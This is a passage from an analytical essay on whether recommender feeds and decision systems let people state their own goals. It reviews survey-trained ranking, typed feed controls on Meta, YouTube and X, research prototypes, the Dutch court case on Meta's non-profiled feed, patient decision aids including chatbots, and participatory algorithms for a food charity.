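Question wording also causes more problems than the table shows. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey had options running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Several platforms had tested different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Cunningham and colleagues add that a platform could use this method to find a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. If they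 are right, users were mostly confirming someone else's decision to demote misinformation, though that decision may well have been a good one.

### Still automation

Surveys give a ranking system a better target. Facebook's old heuristic was wrong about most of the videos it picked, and nobody could have known that without asking viewers. But the system still selects the videos, and the platform writes the question, decides which answers count as a yes, and sets how much weight they get. Viewers are no better able to choose for themselves. By the three-part test for tools, the system still automates the choice, though it uses a better measure of success.

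A rating also applies to a single item, while a user's goals are usually broader. Suppose a woman is learning Portuguese and wants her feed to help. If she says that a cooking video from Lisbon matches her interests, the model may infer that she likes cooking. The survey has no place for her to explain, whereas Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) reports that Facebook now accepts typed requests.

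The model also has to predict survey answers for almost everyone, largely from their behaviour. Without an answer from the nurse, it can't infer why she never watches her documentary any better than before.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how much users' own predictions can add to a recommender's. The film-rating site MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate particular films they hadn't seen. Members left 98.8% of the 3 million prompts unanswered, but 551 of the guesses could be compared with a rating the same person gave later. The guesses correlated at 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding a member's guess about a film to all the information available to the algorithms cut the squared error by 26%. The member's earlier guesses about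 other films could not replace it.

This suggests that people know things about their own taste that a model can't infer from a few past answers. But the evidence is weaker for feeds than it looks, partly because the 551 guesses came from 277 unusually willing members. Ranking a member's own films is closer to what a feed does, and on that task the difference between the members and the trained recommenders could have been due to chance.

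The best defence of surveys is that most people will never tell a platform their goals, however easy it becomes. At most platforms in the 2024 workshop, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control apart from following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document showing that only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to switch the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A survey model improves the feed even for people who have never opened a settings page. Because the platform surveys people at random, it also hears from those who would never volunteer an opinion, and organised groups find surveys harder to manipulate than a "report" button.

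I think this reply is right and gives platforms a good reason to use surveys. It is an argument for better automation, which is all that many people want from a feed. Someone who wants twenty minutes of cheerful videos on the bus loses little by leaving the choice to a system that guesses well. The woman learning Portuguese benefits less, because her ratings may eventually show that she likes videos in Portuguese, but not that she wants them to get harder.

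## Can people steer a feed by stating their goals?

If the woman learning Portuguese could tell the platform in her own words that she wants harder videos, she would set the goal, though the system would still choose the videos. Feeds have had controls for years, but most only let people react to posts the system has already picked.

### Why the old buttons disappointed

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022 and found that people who pressed them often kept getting the kind of video they had rejected. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. One had muted 30 keywords to avoid politics and still saw it. Another used to ask Twitter for less of something, without success. But the person with the 30 muted keywords thought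 that Twitter's "not interested" button worked well, and another participant thought that platforms learned quickly from likes.

A button records whether a user wants to see a post, but not why. In *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026), one participant pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. Keywords miss relevant posts that don't contain them. Another participant wanted opinion articles, but realised that hardly any of them contain the word "opinion".

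Meta found that its ordinary ranking system learns little about what people say they want. The system predicts how likely someone is to press "show less" on each post, so one would expect high predictions for posts that go against the person's stated preferences. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions for these posts with those for posts that fitted the preferences. The 90th-percentile prediction was 0.199 for the unwanted posts and 0.208 for the wanted ones, so the system could hardly tell them apart. People scroll past most of what they don't want without pressing anything, which leaves the system little to learn from.

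### What the platforms accept now

By late 2026 several large platforms besides Facebook let people name topics or type requests. Instagram shows users the topics its AI has inferred they like, and lets them remove some, add others and list what they want less of, but they can't ask for fewer ads. An Engadget reporter who tried this was surprised at how quickly the videos seemed to change, though Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding (*Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*).

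On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for more or less of a topic by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". Other people can repost the request to try it on their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* adds that the request has to be public and lasts 72 hours. To keep it in effect, the woman learning Portuguese would have to post her goal publicly about ten times a month.

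YouTube first tested a prompt that would change a person's existing Home feed, according to 9to5Google's *YouTube testing new ‘Home’ page with more control over suggested content*. In the current version, the prompt creates a separate feed beside it. YouTube's help page describes this as an experiment, available in English in the United States, and says that a prompt expires after 30 days without use. Social Media Today reports that users can now have up to eight of these feeds. PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt* reports that users must have their watch history switched on, and that what they watch in a custom feed may influence their Home recommendations. A typed goal can therefore affect the Home feed, but only through what the user watches.

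X offers paying users separate timelines on more than 75 topics, and anyone can "snooze" a topic such as politics in the main feed, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). A snooze lasts 24 hours. So on Threads, YouTube and X, most requests either expire soon or apply only to a separate feed. These controls suit short-term aims, such as avoiding the result of last night's match, better than a goal that will take two years.

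### The articulation gap

A text box doesn't help people who don't know what to write in it. People want a feed of their own but don't foresee the choices involved in describing one, a problem that Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. Someone who asks for "funny posts" hasn't said how much sarcasm they want or whether political jokes count. They connect this gap with two findings from psychology: people think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and when they plan, they imagine things going well and overlook what could go wrong.

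Librarians have long faced the same problem. They treat a reader's first request as provisional and ask questions until they know what she is after. The feed elicitation interview gives this job to a language model, which works through three stages:

1. **Purpose.** What should a post do for the reader? She might want practical tips, or something soothing after work.
2. **Topics.** Which subjects belong in the feed, and which borderline ones don't? A reader who likes science may want astronomy but no human biology.
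3. **Qualities.** What tone, depth or style does she prefer, and what would spoil a post that is on the right topic?

The model presents one question at a time, with examples. After each answer, the person rates how much the preference matters, from "mildly preferred" to "essential". The model then writes a detailed description of the feed, which the person can correct. A language model discards irrelevant posts and scores the rest based on that description, without using likes or any other engagement.

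Popowski and colleagues tested the interview on 400 Americans. Everyone first described a feed in their own words. Half then took the interview, while the other half wrote a second description using written advice that covered much the same points as the interviewer's questions. Each person compared the feeds from their first and second descriptions without being told which was which.

| How people made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
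|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The advice alone made no clear difference, so answering questions seems to have helped more than knowing what to think about. But nobody compared an interview feed directly with an advice feed, and the difference between the two groups was modest. Individual posts also improved modestly. People liked 56% of the posts in their interview feed, up from 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

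The interview may bring out preferences that people already had, or it may create them. One participant had asked only for news of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. When the interviewer asked about tone, the participant chose "factual" and rated it essential, and later preferred the interview feed because the other contained a lot of opinions. This fan may have always disliked opinions and never thought to mention it, or the question may have made them notice something they would otherwise have scrolled past. People who took the interview also rated their first feed lower than the other group rated theirs, which fits either explanation. Repeating the interview a month later would help show which is right, since a preference created by the interview is less likely to come up again.

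Many of the 29% who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive. The interviewer has no information about which posts exist, so it can collect requirements that hardly any post meets. One person who wanted posts about Star Wars got several unrelated ones, apparently because the other requirements outweighed the main one.

### Keeping a feed in order

Popowski's participants judged their feeds once, in a paid session of about 40 minutes. El Malki and colleagues let 15 Bluesky users use Bonsai, their feed-building program, for a median of 11 days. The user types a description, and a language model suggests which accounts and feeds to draw on and what to include or limit. The user can edit all of this and then choose how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the order.

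Starting a feed was easy. One participant, who had built feeds with older tools that required logical rules, thought five minutes' work would have taken hours with those tools. Maintaining the feed was harder. Four people kept refining theirs and thought it worth the effort, and five made few changes and were content. The other six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built another. All 15 participants were active Bluesky users and 14 were academics, so the general public would probably give up sooner.

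On most platforms, liking a post is a friendly gesture that also affects what the algorithm shows next. With Bonsai, one participant could like and reply to posts without worrying about that effect. Others said that following someone out of politeness had less effect on their feed. But stating a preference can be more uncomfortable than clicking. One person wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict.

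Goyal and colleagues looked more closely at what makes control feel like work. They built three versions of their program, Pilot, each adding controls to the one before, and ten people tried all three in a session of about 75 minutes. All three versions used the same ranking method.

| Version | What people could do | Trusted its interpretation | Found that it interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
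| Simple | Choose sources and rate posts on four levels | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Middle | Also filter by keyword or author, type requests, and edit a list of their preferences | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Full | Also match posts by meaning, set weights, click on topics inside a post, see explanations and undo changes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

More controls didn't necessarily mean more effort. Four participants found a simpler version more demanding than a richer one, mainly because they had trouble when something went wrong. The middle version listed their rules but didn't show what the rules had done. One participant banned a dietary term and emptied the feed, because the filter removed every post that mentioned it. In the full version, they changed the rule to match by meaning, and the useful posts came back. Another participant saw a post about Elon Musk and podcasts, and could ask for more of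 one and less of the other.

People mostly discovered mistakes by reading the feed rather than by inspecting the settings. Usually the program had inferred the right preference but given it too much weight. For example, someone who marked a few food posts as preferred soon saw little else. To fix this, people have to know which of their actions caused the problem and be able to undo it easily. One participant expected their hasty ratings to gradually make the feed worse, and expected to clean up the list of preferences every couple of days.

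This is weak evidence that the full version is the best. Half the participants tried the full version first and half tried the middle version first, and seven of the ten preferred whichever they had tried first. The study is more useful for showing what people couldn't ask for in any version. Six wanted more variety or balance, but rules about individual posts can't specify the mix of the whole feed. One person liked the idea of an algorithm that ignored their instructions about 10% of the time. Popowski's participants also found that their carefully specified feeds were repetitive.

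### Feeds ranked by values

A person could name values instead of topics. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model labels the values that each post expresses. The user then sets a slider for each value between −1 (show less of it) and +1 (show more), and the program ranks the posts accordingly. Schwartz's theory also describes which values conflict, as achievement and caring tend to, so a user who raises both should expect a compromise between them.

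In the first of two experiments, 141 people saw two versions of their own Twitter feed side by side. One was in Twitter's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised feeds ranked by "caring" 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity". In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to adjust the ranking themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one.

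These percentages overstate how often people recognised the feed, because a person who can't tell the feeds apart will still guess right half the time. If everyone either recognised the feed or guessed, 61.5% means that people recognised it in only 23% of the comparisons. The sliders certainly changed the feed, since the value-ranked order had almost nothing in common with Twitter's. With several sliders, though, most people couldn't see their own choices in the result and would have had trouble fixing it.

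People may also recognise that a feed follows their values without wanting to read it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who asked people which feed followed their values as a sensible first test of whether the method worked at all, acknowledge that what people want to see may not match their personal values. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may still prefer to read about football.

### How much a request counts

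In all these experiments, the programs that ranked posts were not designed to keep people on a platform. Meta's Shape Your Feed adds stated preferences to a commercial feed, which weighs them against predicted engagement.

The system keeps an editable profile of each user in ordinary language, listing what she likes and dislikes and how strongly. She can add to it by typing, by talking to Meta's AI assistant, or by tapping one of several suggested reasons under a post. A language model merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and adds related interests she may not have mentioned. When she states a new interest, the system searches for matching posts, though it keeps the ones that a model based on her past behaviour ranks highest.

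Each time she opens the feed, another language model scores how well every candidate fits the profile. Posts that match a dislike get a negative score. The system then removes all posts below a threshold, a step called pruning, and ranks the others by a blend:

final score = α × stated fit + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the woman learning Portuguese has asked for lessons and said that she never wants to see gambling. With invented scores, and a pruning threshold of −0.5, three videos might compare like this:

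| Video | Stated fit | Predicted engagement | Final score if α = 0.2 | Final score if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese lesson | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Gambling clip | −0.8 | 0.9 | Removed | Removed |

The lesson ranks above the quarrel only when α is above about 0.38. If α is 0.2, the quarrel comes first, even though the profile records her wishes perfectly. Xu and colleagues don't give the value Meta uses or describe any way for users to change it. Meta therefore decides how far a person's goals can override its prediction of what will hold her attention. Bonsai leaves the equivalent decision to the user, who can tell it to put relevance ahead of popularity.

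Pruning makes a refusal much stronger than a request. Without pruning, the gambling clip would score 0.56 when α is 0.2 and easily outrank the lesson. Pruning removes the clip however high its predicted engagement. A user can therefore keep things out of her feed fairly reliably, provided the model recognises them, but she only partly controls what comes first.

Meta reports that the model that scores how well posts fit a user's preferences was 98.85% accurate in an automated test. But the figures imply that only about 3% of the posts in that test matched the user's preferences, so a program that never found a match would have been about 97% accurate. On 1,029 examples labelled by people, a quarter of the posts the model counted as matches were not matches, and it missed a quarter of the real matches.

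Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada. It also tested a version that had the new buttons, with their suggested reasons, but didn't use the answers to rerank the feed. The table compares both versions with Meta's ordinary feed. "Interest consumption" measures whether people take up new interests and stay with them.

| Change from the ordinary feed | Buttons without reranking | Full system |
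|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (could be chance) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (could be chance) | −2.74% |
| Interest consumption | −0.029% (could be chance) | +0.16% |

People used the new buttons more than the old ones in both versions, but their feeds improved only when the system acted on their answers. A platform could therefore report that people are using its controls more, even if the controls don't improve their feeds. Even when the system did act on the answers, the improvement was small. Someone who used to dismiss 100 posts a month would now dismiss about 98.

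The test also provides little evidence about typed goals, because participants could only tap the suggested reasons. Meta imposed this limit to keep differences between interfaces from affecting the results. The test shows that acting on more precise complaints makes a feed slightly less annoying. It is still unknown whether a request like "Portuguese videos that get gradually harder" would produce a useful feed, and the model would have to judge difficulty as well as topic.

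Xu and colleagues admit that few users volunteer feedback, and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking. If the test results are averages over all users, those who used the buttons may have gained more than the table shows. A system trained on surveys can also help people who give no feedback, because it needs answers from only a few people. Meta's researchers plan to have the system ask questions when a person's interests seem to be shifting, which would make it more like Popowski's interviewer.

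X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has other doubts. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) describes a prototype that turns a typed request into a set of sliders for topics such as science and sport. Bier wrote that X had tried many such designs, but that it was unclear whether people could express their preferences this way or whether X could turn them into a good timeline. He also asked whether X should override a user's choice to opt out of news when there is an earthquake or a terrorist attack. Better interviews and language models may reduce the first two doubts, which are about technique, but the question of overrides would remain even if the technique were perfect. An earthquake warning is a good reason for an exception if the user lives nearby, but a platform that makes its own exceptions can also make them for things that merely attract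 attention.

### A choice that lasts

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how far a platform can ignore a choice it has offered, mainly through two rules. As the legal scholar Golunova explains, Article 27 requires online platforms to be open about how their recommender systems work and to make any option for changing the order of posts accessible. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. Platforms usually comply by offering a feed with the newest posts first.

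Neither article requires a platform to ask people for their goals. The woman learning Portuguese has a right to a feed without profiling, but that feed won't take her goal into account. She can direct personalised ranking towards it only if the platform chooses to provide a way.

Facebook and Instagram had a feed without profiling, but the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. In April 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations complained about this to the Irish regulator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch elections in October.

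The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that people must act deliberately to choose the feed without profiling, so it makes no sense to treat a tap on another section as a decision to undo that choice. The court also reasoned that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and undermines their autonomy. The judge ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice and make the option easy to find. The court was right to treat persistence as part of the choice, because most people will eventually stop making a choice they have to renew several times a day.

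Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling, though about 4% of users had to wait until March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of disobedience at €100,000 a day. By then, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, but it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in separate proceedings.

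Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reconsider the facts. Fabbri was still awaiting its decision at the end of July. The order covers only Dutch users, who may get the old design back if Meta wins. A win for Bits of Freedom could influence courts elsewhere in the EU, because the European Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against very large platforms, hasn't yet explained in detail what Article 27 requires of a design.

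It is unclear whether the same reasoning would apply to a typed request that expires. Threads tells users in advance that a Dear Algo post lasts three days, whereas Facebook and Instagram undid a setting that people had reason to think was permanent. The question didn't arise in the EU at launch, because Meta introduced Dear Algo only in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions. The appeal judges didn't consider this, because the group hadn't attached a claim to it. A platform could therefore remember someone's choice and still make it unattractive. That would make it harder to interpret data on how many people use the option. The Commission sought such data in August 2025, when it invited bids for research on how often people switch to a feed without profiling or adjust their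 recommendations in other ways.

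## What happens when decision systems ask people for their goals?

Ignoring people's goals does more harm in a decision about an operation or a food delivery than in a feed, where it wastes part of someone's evening. Some decision systems ask for the goals of the person who will decide, such as a patient choosing a treatment. Others ask people who will be affected by somebody else's decision, such as the staff of a food pantry.

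Two patients, Ann and Ben, have equally bad knees. A model predicts that a knee replacement has an 80% chance of ending most of the pain for each of them, after three months of difficult recovery. Ann wants to go hill walking again, so she values the relief at 10 and counts the recovery as a loss of 3. Ben is happy reading and looks after his disabled wife, so he values the relief at 4 and counts three months off his feet as a loss of 5.

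Ann: 0.8 × 10 − 3 = +5

Ben: 0.8 × 4 − 5 = −1.8

Ann should have the operation and Ben should not. A more accurate model wouldn't change this, because Ben would be worse off by 1 even if success were certain. A surgeon can't get the 4 and the 5 from a scan, and Ben may not know them until someone explains what recovery involves.

### Helping patients decide

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites for choices like Ben's. An aid sets out the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out how much those benefits and harms matter to them. It suits choices with no "correct" medical option, as *The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal testing, puts it. An aid doesn't have to recommend anything, so it resembles the exploring version of the loan office, with the patient in the officer's role.

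Researchers have tested decision aids far more thoroughly than any other tool of this kind. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey et al., 2024), a Cochrane review, combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including cancer screening, heart treatment and joint replacement.

| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty of evidence |
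|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.9 points higher | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Unsure of own values (0 to 100) | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
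| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

For example, if 20 in 100 patients made a choice that matched their informed values under usual care, the ratios imply that about 35 would do so with an aid. If 25 in 100 left the decision to the doctor under usual care, about 18 would do so with an aid.

The main purpose of asking patients about their values is to help them make choices that match, but the evidence that decision aids achieve this is weaker than the evidence that they improve knowledge. Researchers measure the match by asking patients what they value and judging whether the treatment fits. An aid that has just taken a patient through her values may make her answers more consistent as well as improve her choice. "Usual care" could also mean general information or nothing at all, so part of the benefit may come from giving people facts rather than helping them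 with their values.

The finding on regret is weaker evidence against decision aids than it seems, because Ann may regret a well-considered operation if it fails, and a patient who never heard of the alternatives has little to regret. Still, there is no sign in these trials that patients end up happier with what they chose. Stacey and colleagues also left open whether aids help people keep to a treatment and how they affect costs. Using an aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half.

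Some decision aids show disappointing results when tested individually. More than 26,000 patients have used a German website about treatments for prostate cancer, but a large randomised trial of the website found no effect on the chosen outcomes after four weeks. *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer evaluating local treatment* then compared 880 users' answers immediately before and after they used the site. Their decisional conflict, a 0-to-100 measure of how torn and unsure people feel, fell from 37.5 to 20.1.

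That drop is hard to interpret without a comparison group. In the trial reported in *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, decisional conflict fell from 43 to 9 among patients who had counselling and an aid, and from 57 to 10 among those who had only counselling. Without the second group, readers would have credited the aid with the effect of the counselling.

### Decision aids that hold a conversation

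A printed aid has the same questions for everyone, but a language model could respond to Ben's remark about his wife with a question about who else might look after her. The trials so far are small, and their results are mixed.

Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or urinary symptoms to use ChatGPT before their first visit, after it, or not at all. Using the chatbot made no difference to decisional conflict, either immediately or three months later, but conflict was already low, which left little room for improvement. Patients asked the chatbot questions, and it was not specifically instructed to find out what mattered to them, so the trial tested a source of information more than a decision aid.

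A chatbot that did start from patients' goals seems to have done better. In *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot to people with bad hips or knees before they saw a surgeon. Patients who used it averaged 8.3 on the part of the conflict scale that measures uncertainty about one's values, compared with 22.6 for the others. But this preliminary analysis included 51 patients and tested several parts of the scale, and the four significant results all passed the usual threshold fairly narrowly.

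*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that suggests treatments based on a young patient's answers to a questionnaire about preferences. Three specialists rated its output for ten past cases. They found 97% of it acceptable in acknowledging the patient's preferences, but only 60% acceptable in factual accuracy. In three cases, for example, it proposed a drug based on an earlier success that had depended on a combination of drugs. These results are worrying because patients may trust such advice more than they should when it mentions their own concerns.

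No two specialists recommended the same treatment in more than one of the ten cases. Either several treatments were reasonable, in which case the patient's preferences should count for a lot, or the specialists' choices were partly arbitrary. Patients who gave feedback on the tool liked the questionnaire because it made them think before the appointment about what they wanted to raise.

Experts can check every sentence of a leaflet before a patient reads it, but a chatbot's answer may change with the wording of the question. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that even an accurate answer can undermine a patient's autonomy if it is unbalanced. Ben could hear only true statements about knee replacements and still misunderstand his options.

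### A charity's votes

Ben can set the payoffs for the decision about his knee because he and his wife bear most of the consequences, but a bank can't let the baker set the payoffs for his loan, since he would choose ones that got him the money. When one decision affects people who want different things, somebody has to combine their answers.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops ring the charity when they have food about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled over 100 donations, and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest pantry saves volunteers time but disadvantages poorer neighbourhoods, because donors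 tend to be in wealthier areas. No dataset contains the right way to weigh volunteers' time against a neighbourhood's poverty.

The researchers therefore asked 3 employees, 8 recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last delivery. From these choices a program estimated how much weight, β, each person gave to each factor, x:

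score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

The statistical method adds random noise to the scores because people don't always answer consistently. Suppose a volunteer's weights are +3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, with both factors scaled from 0 to 1 and all others ignored. A pantry in a poor, distant area, with values of 0.8 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time, gets a score of 1.4. A nearby pantry with values of 0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.7, so the model sends the food to the poorer area.

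Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who finished the study, 10 preferred the model learned from their choices and 5 preferred the rules they wrote. On 50 new pairs, the learned models agreed with people's answers about 83% of the time on average, and the written rules about 78%. One participant's learned model agreed with their answers only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

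The two methods sometimes brought out different goals in the same person. An employee favoured poor areas when she wrote rules but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, which made her think of real deliveries. She kept the learned model because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his rules because he thought a policy should follow from principles, although they matched his own answers only 76% of the time, against 90% for the learned model. These differences are much like the one between "wants" and "shoulds" in the Netflix watch list, except that here people could see both sets of goals and choose which should represent them.

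For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, each ranking gives m − k points to the one in position k. The rankings are weighted by how much influence participants said each group should have, which averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. The table shows an invented vote on three pantries in which the members of each group agree.

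| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 92 | 119 | 89 |

Pantry B wins, although only the volunteers put it first. If only first choices counted, A would win with the staff's 46 votes. The Borda rule tends to pick a compromise, which probably suits a charity that needs all four groups to stay.

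The system then shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher decides. Most participants wanted to keep a person in that role. One employee pointed out that a computer would never have information on who loves peaches and bakes pies with them. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, this is a relevant fact that the model lacks.

### What the votes changed

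Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers' own.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
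| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm would have sent food to more places and poorer ones, over slightly shorter distances. But improving both equity and distance suggests that the dispatchers had been overlooking good matches, so much of the gain may come from having a computer consider every eligible recipient each time. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index, 32. To find out what participation added, the researchers would have needed to compare the algorithm with one whose weights were picked by an engineer. The test was also a simulation in which pantries could not refuse food and volunteers could not decline drives. The algorithm had not yet been tested in the field.

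The effects on the participants are clearer, though the evidence comes from interviews with people who had chosen to spend hours in sessions. All of them thought that including several groups made the algorithm fairer. Employees discovered that they had been using different criteria, and that volunteers minded driving less than they had assumed. One volunteer came to trust the charity less because she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Since what she learned was true, her reaction is not an argument against showing people the models.

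The people who eat the food had the most at stake, but nobody asked them and they had no vote. Lee and colleagues gave practical reasons for this. Recipients rarely know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry staff spoke on their behalf. The researchers hoped to include recipients later.

Participants also had little influence over the method. When the researchers asked about alternatives to the Borda rule, three people found it hard to think of any, and one of them accepted the rule for that reason. Later work with the Kultur Komitee, a Swiss citizens' committee that funds cultural projects, gives members more say over the rule. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a slider that members use to choose how much of a budget of up to 380,000 francs an algorithm should allocate based on their votes. They can see the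 results of different settings before agreeing on one, and they allocate the rest by discussion.

The algorithm, called the Method of Equal Shares, gives every voter an equal part of the money to spend on projects they support. Suppose ten members have 100,000 francs for projects that cost 20,000 each. Six members want theatre and four want music. Funding the projects with the most votes would pay for five plays. With equal shares, the theatre lovers' 60,000 francs pay for three plays and the music lovers' 40,000 for two concerts. In a newer version, *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), members also vote beforehand on how much the algorithm should weigh individual votes against the group's shared aims.

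Not all newer food rescue software asks people for their goals. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) describes software that finds food banks for truckloads of rejected food, a job that one manager had done by hand with similarly uneven results. Its form asks drivers where they are going and what they are carrying, but not how they think the food should be shared.

### Consultation without power

Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, want people to help design a system from the beginning instead of just supplying it with preferences. They write about recommender systems, but the argument applies equally to a food charity or a bank. Users, creators and others affected by the system would join the designers in deciding what problem to solve, whether it needs a recommender, which data to use and how to measure success. They rank four levels of influence, from lowest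 to highest: consultation (people give opinions), involvement (they contribute to decisions), participation (they can guide the process and the agenda) and co-production (they have an equal say in the goals and outcomes). In co-production, participants could stop a system from being released.

They also distinguish "power to" from "power over". The woman learning Portuguese has the power to type a request into her feed, but no power over how much weight the feed gives it.

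Ekstrand and colleagues propose a research programme, and they say most of its methods don't exist yet. Evaluation measures are hard even for specialists to interpret, and a global platform has too many users to bring into workshops, so they suggest starting with small groups, such as teachers who need reading material for their classes. They also concede that companies that earn money from engagement have a reason not to share control. Better workshops won't remove that obstacle, which may be the biggest.

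Companies may use a show of participation to make a system look legitimate, which critics call "participation-washing". Many projects hold only one workshop, on a design that already exists. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people grow tired of repeated consultations that lead to nothing. Green similarly objected that human oversight can make an algorithm look respectable even when the clerk overseeing it can't really correct it.

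*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) makes a deeper objection to the Pittsburgh project, among others. It argues that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control, using the example of software that assigns pupils to schools. A parent who ranks five poor schools, however carefully, cannot use the ranking to ask the city to improve them. Likewise, participants in Pittsburgh could weigh driving time against poverty but could not propose that the charity hire drivers, which might have made the trade-off less painful.

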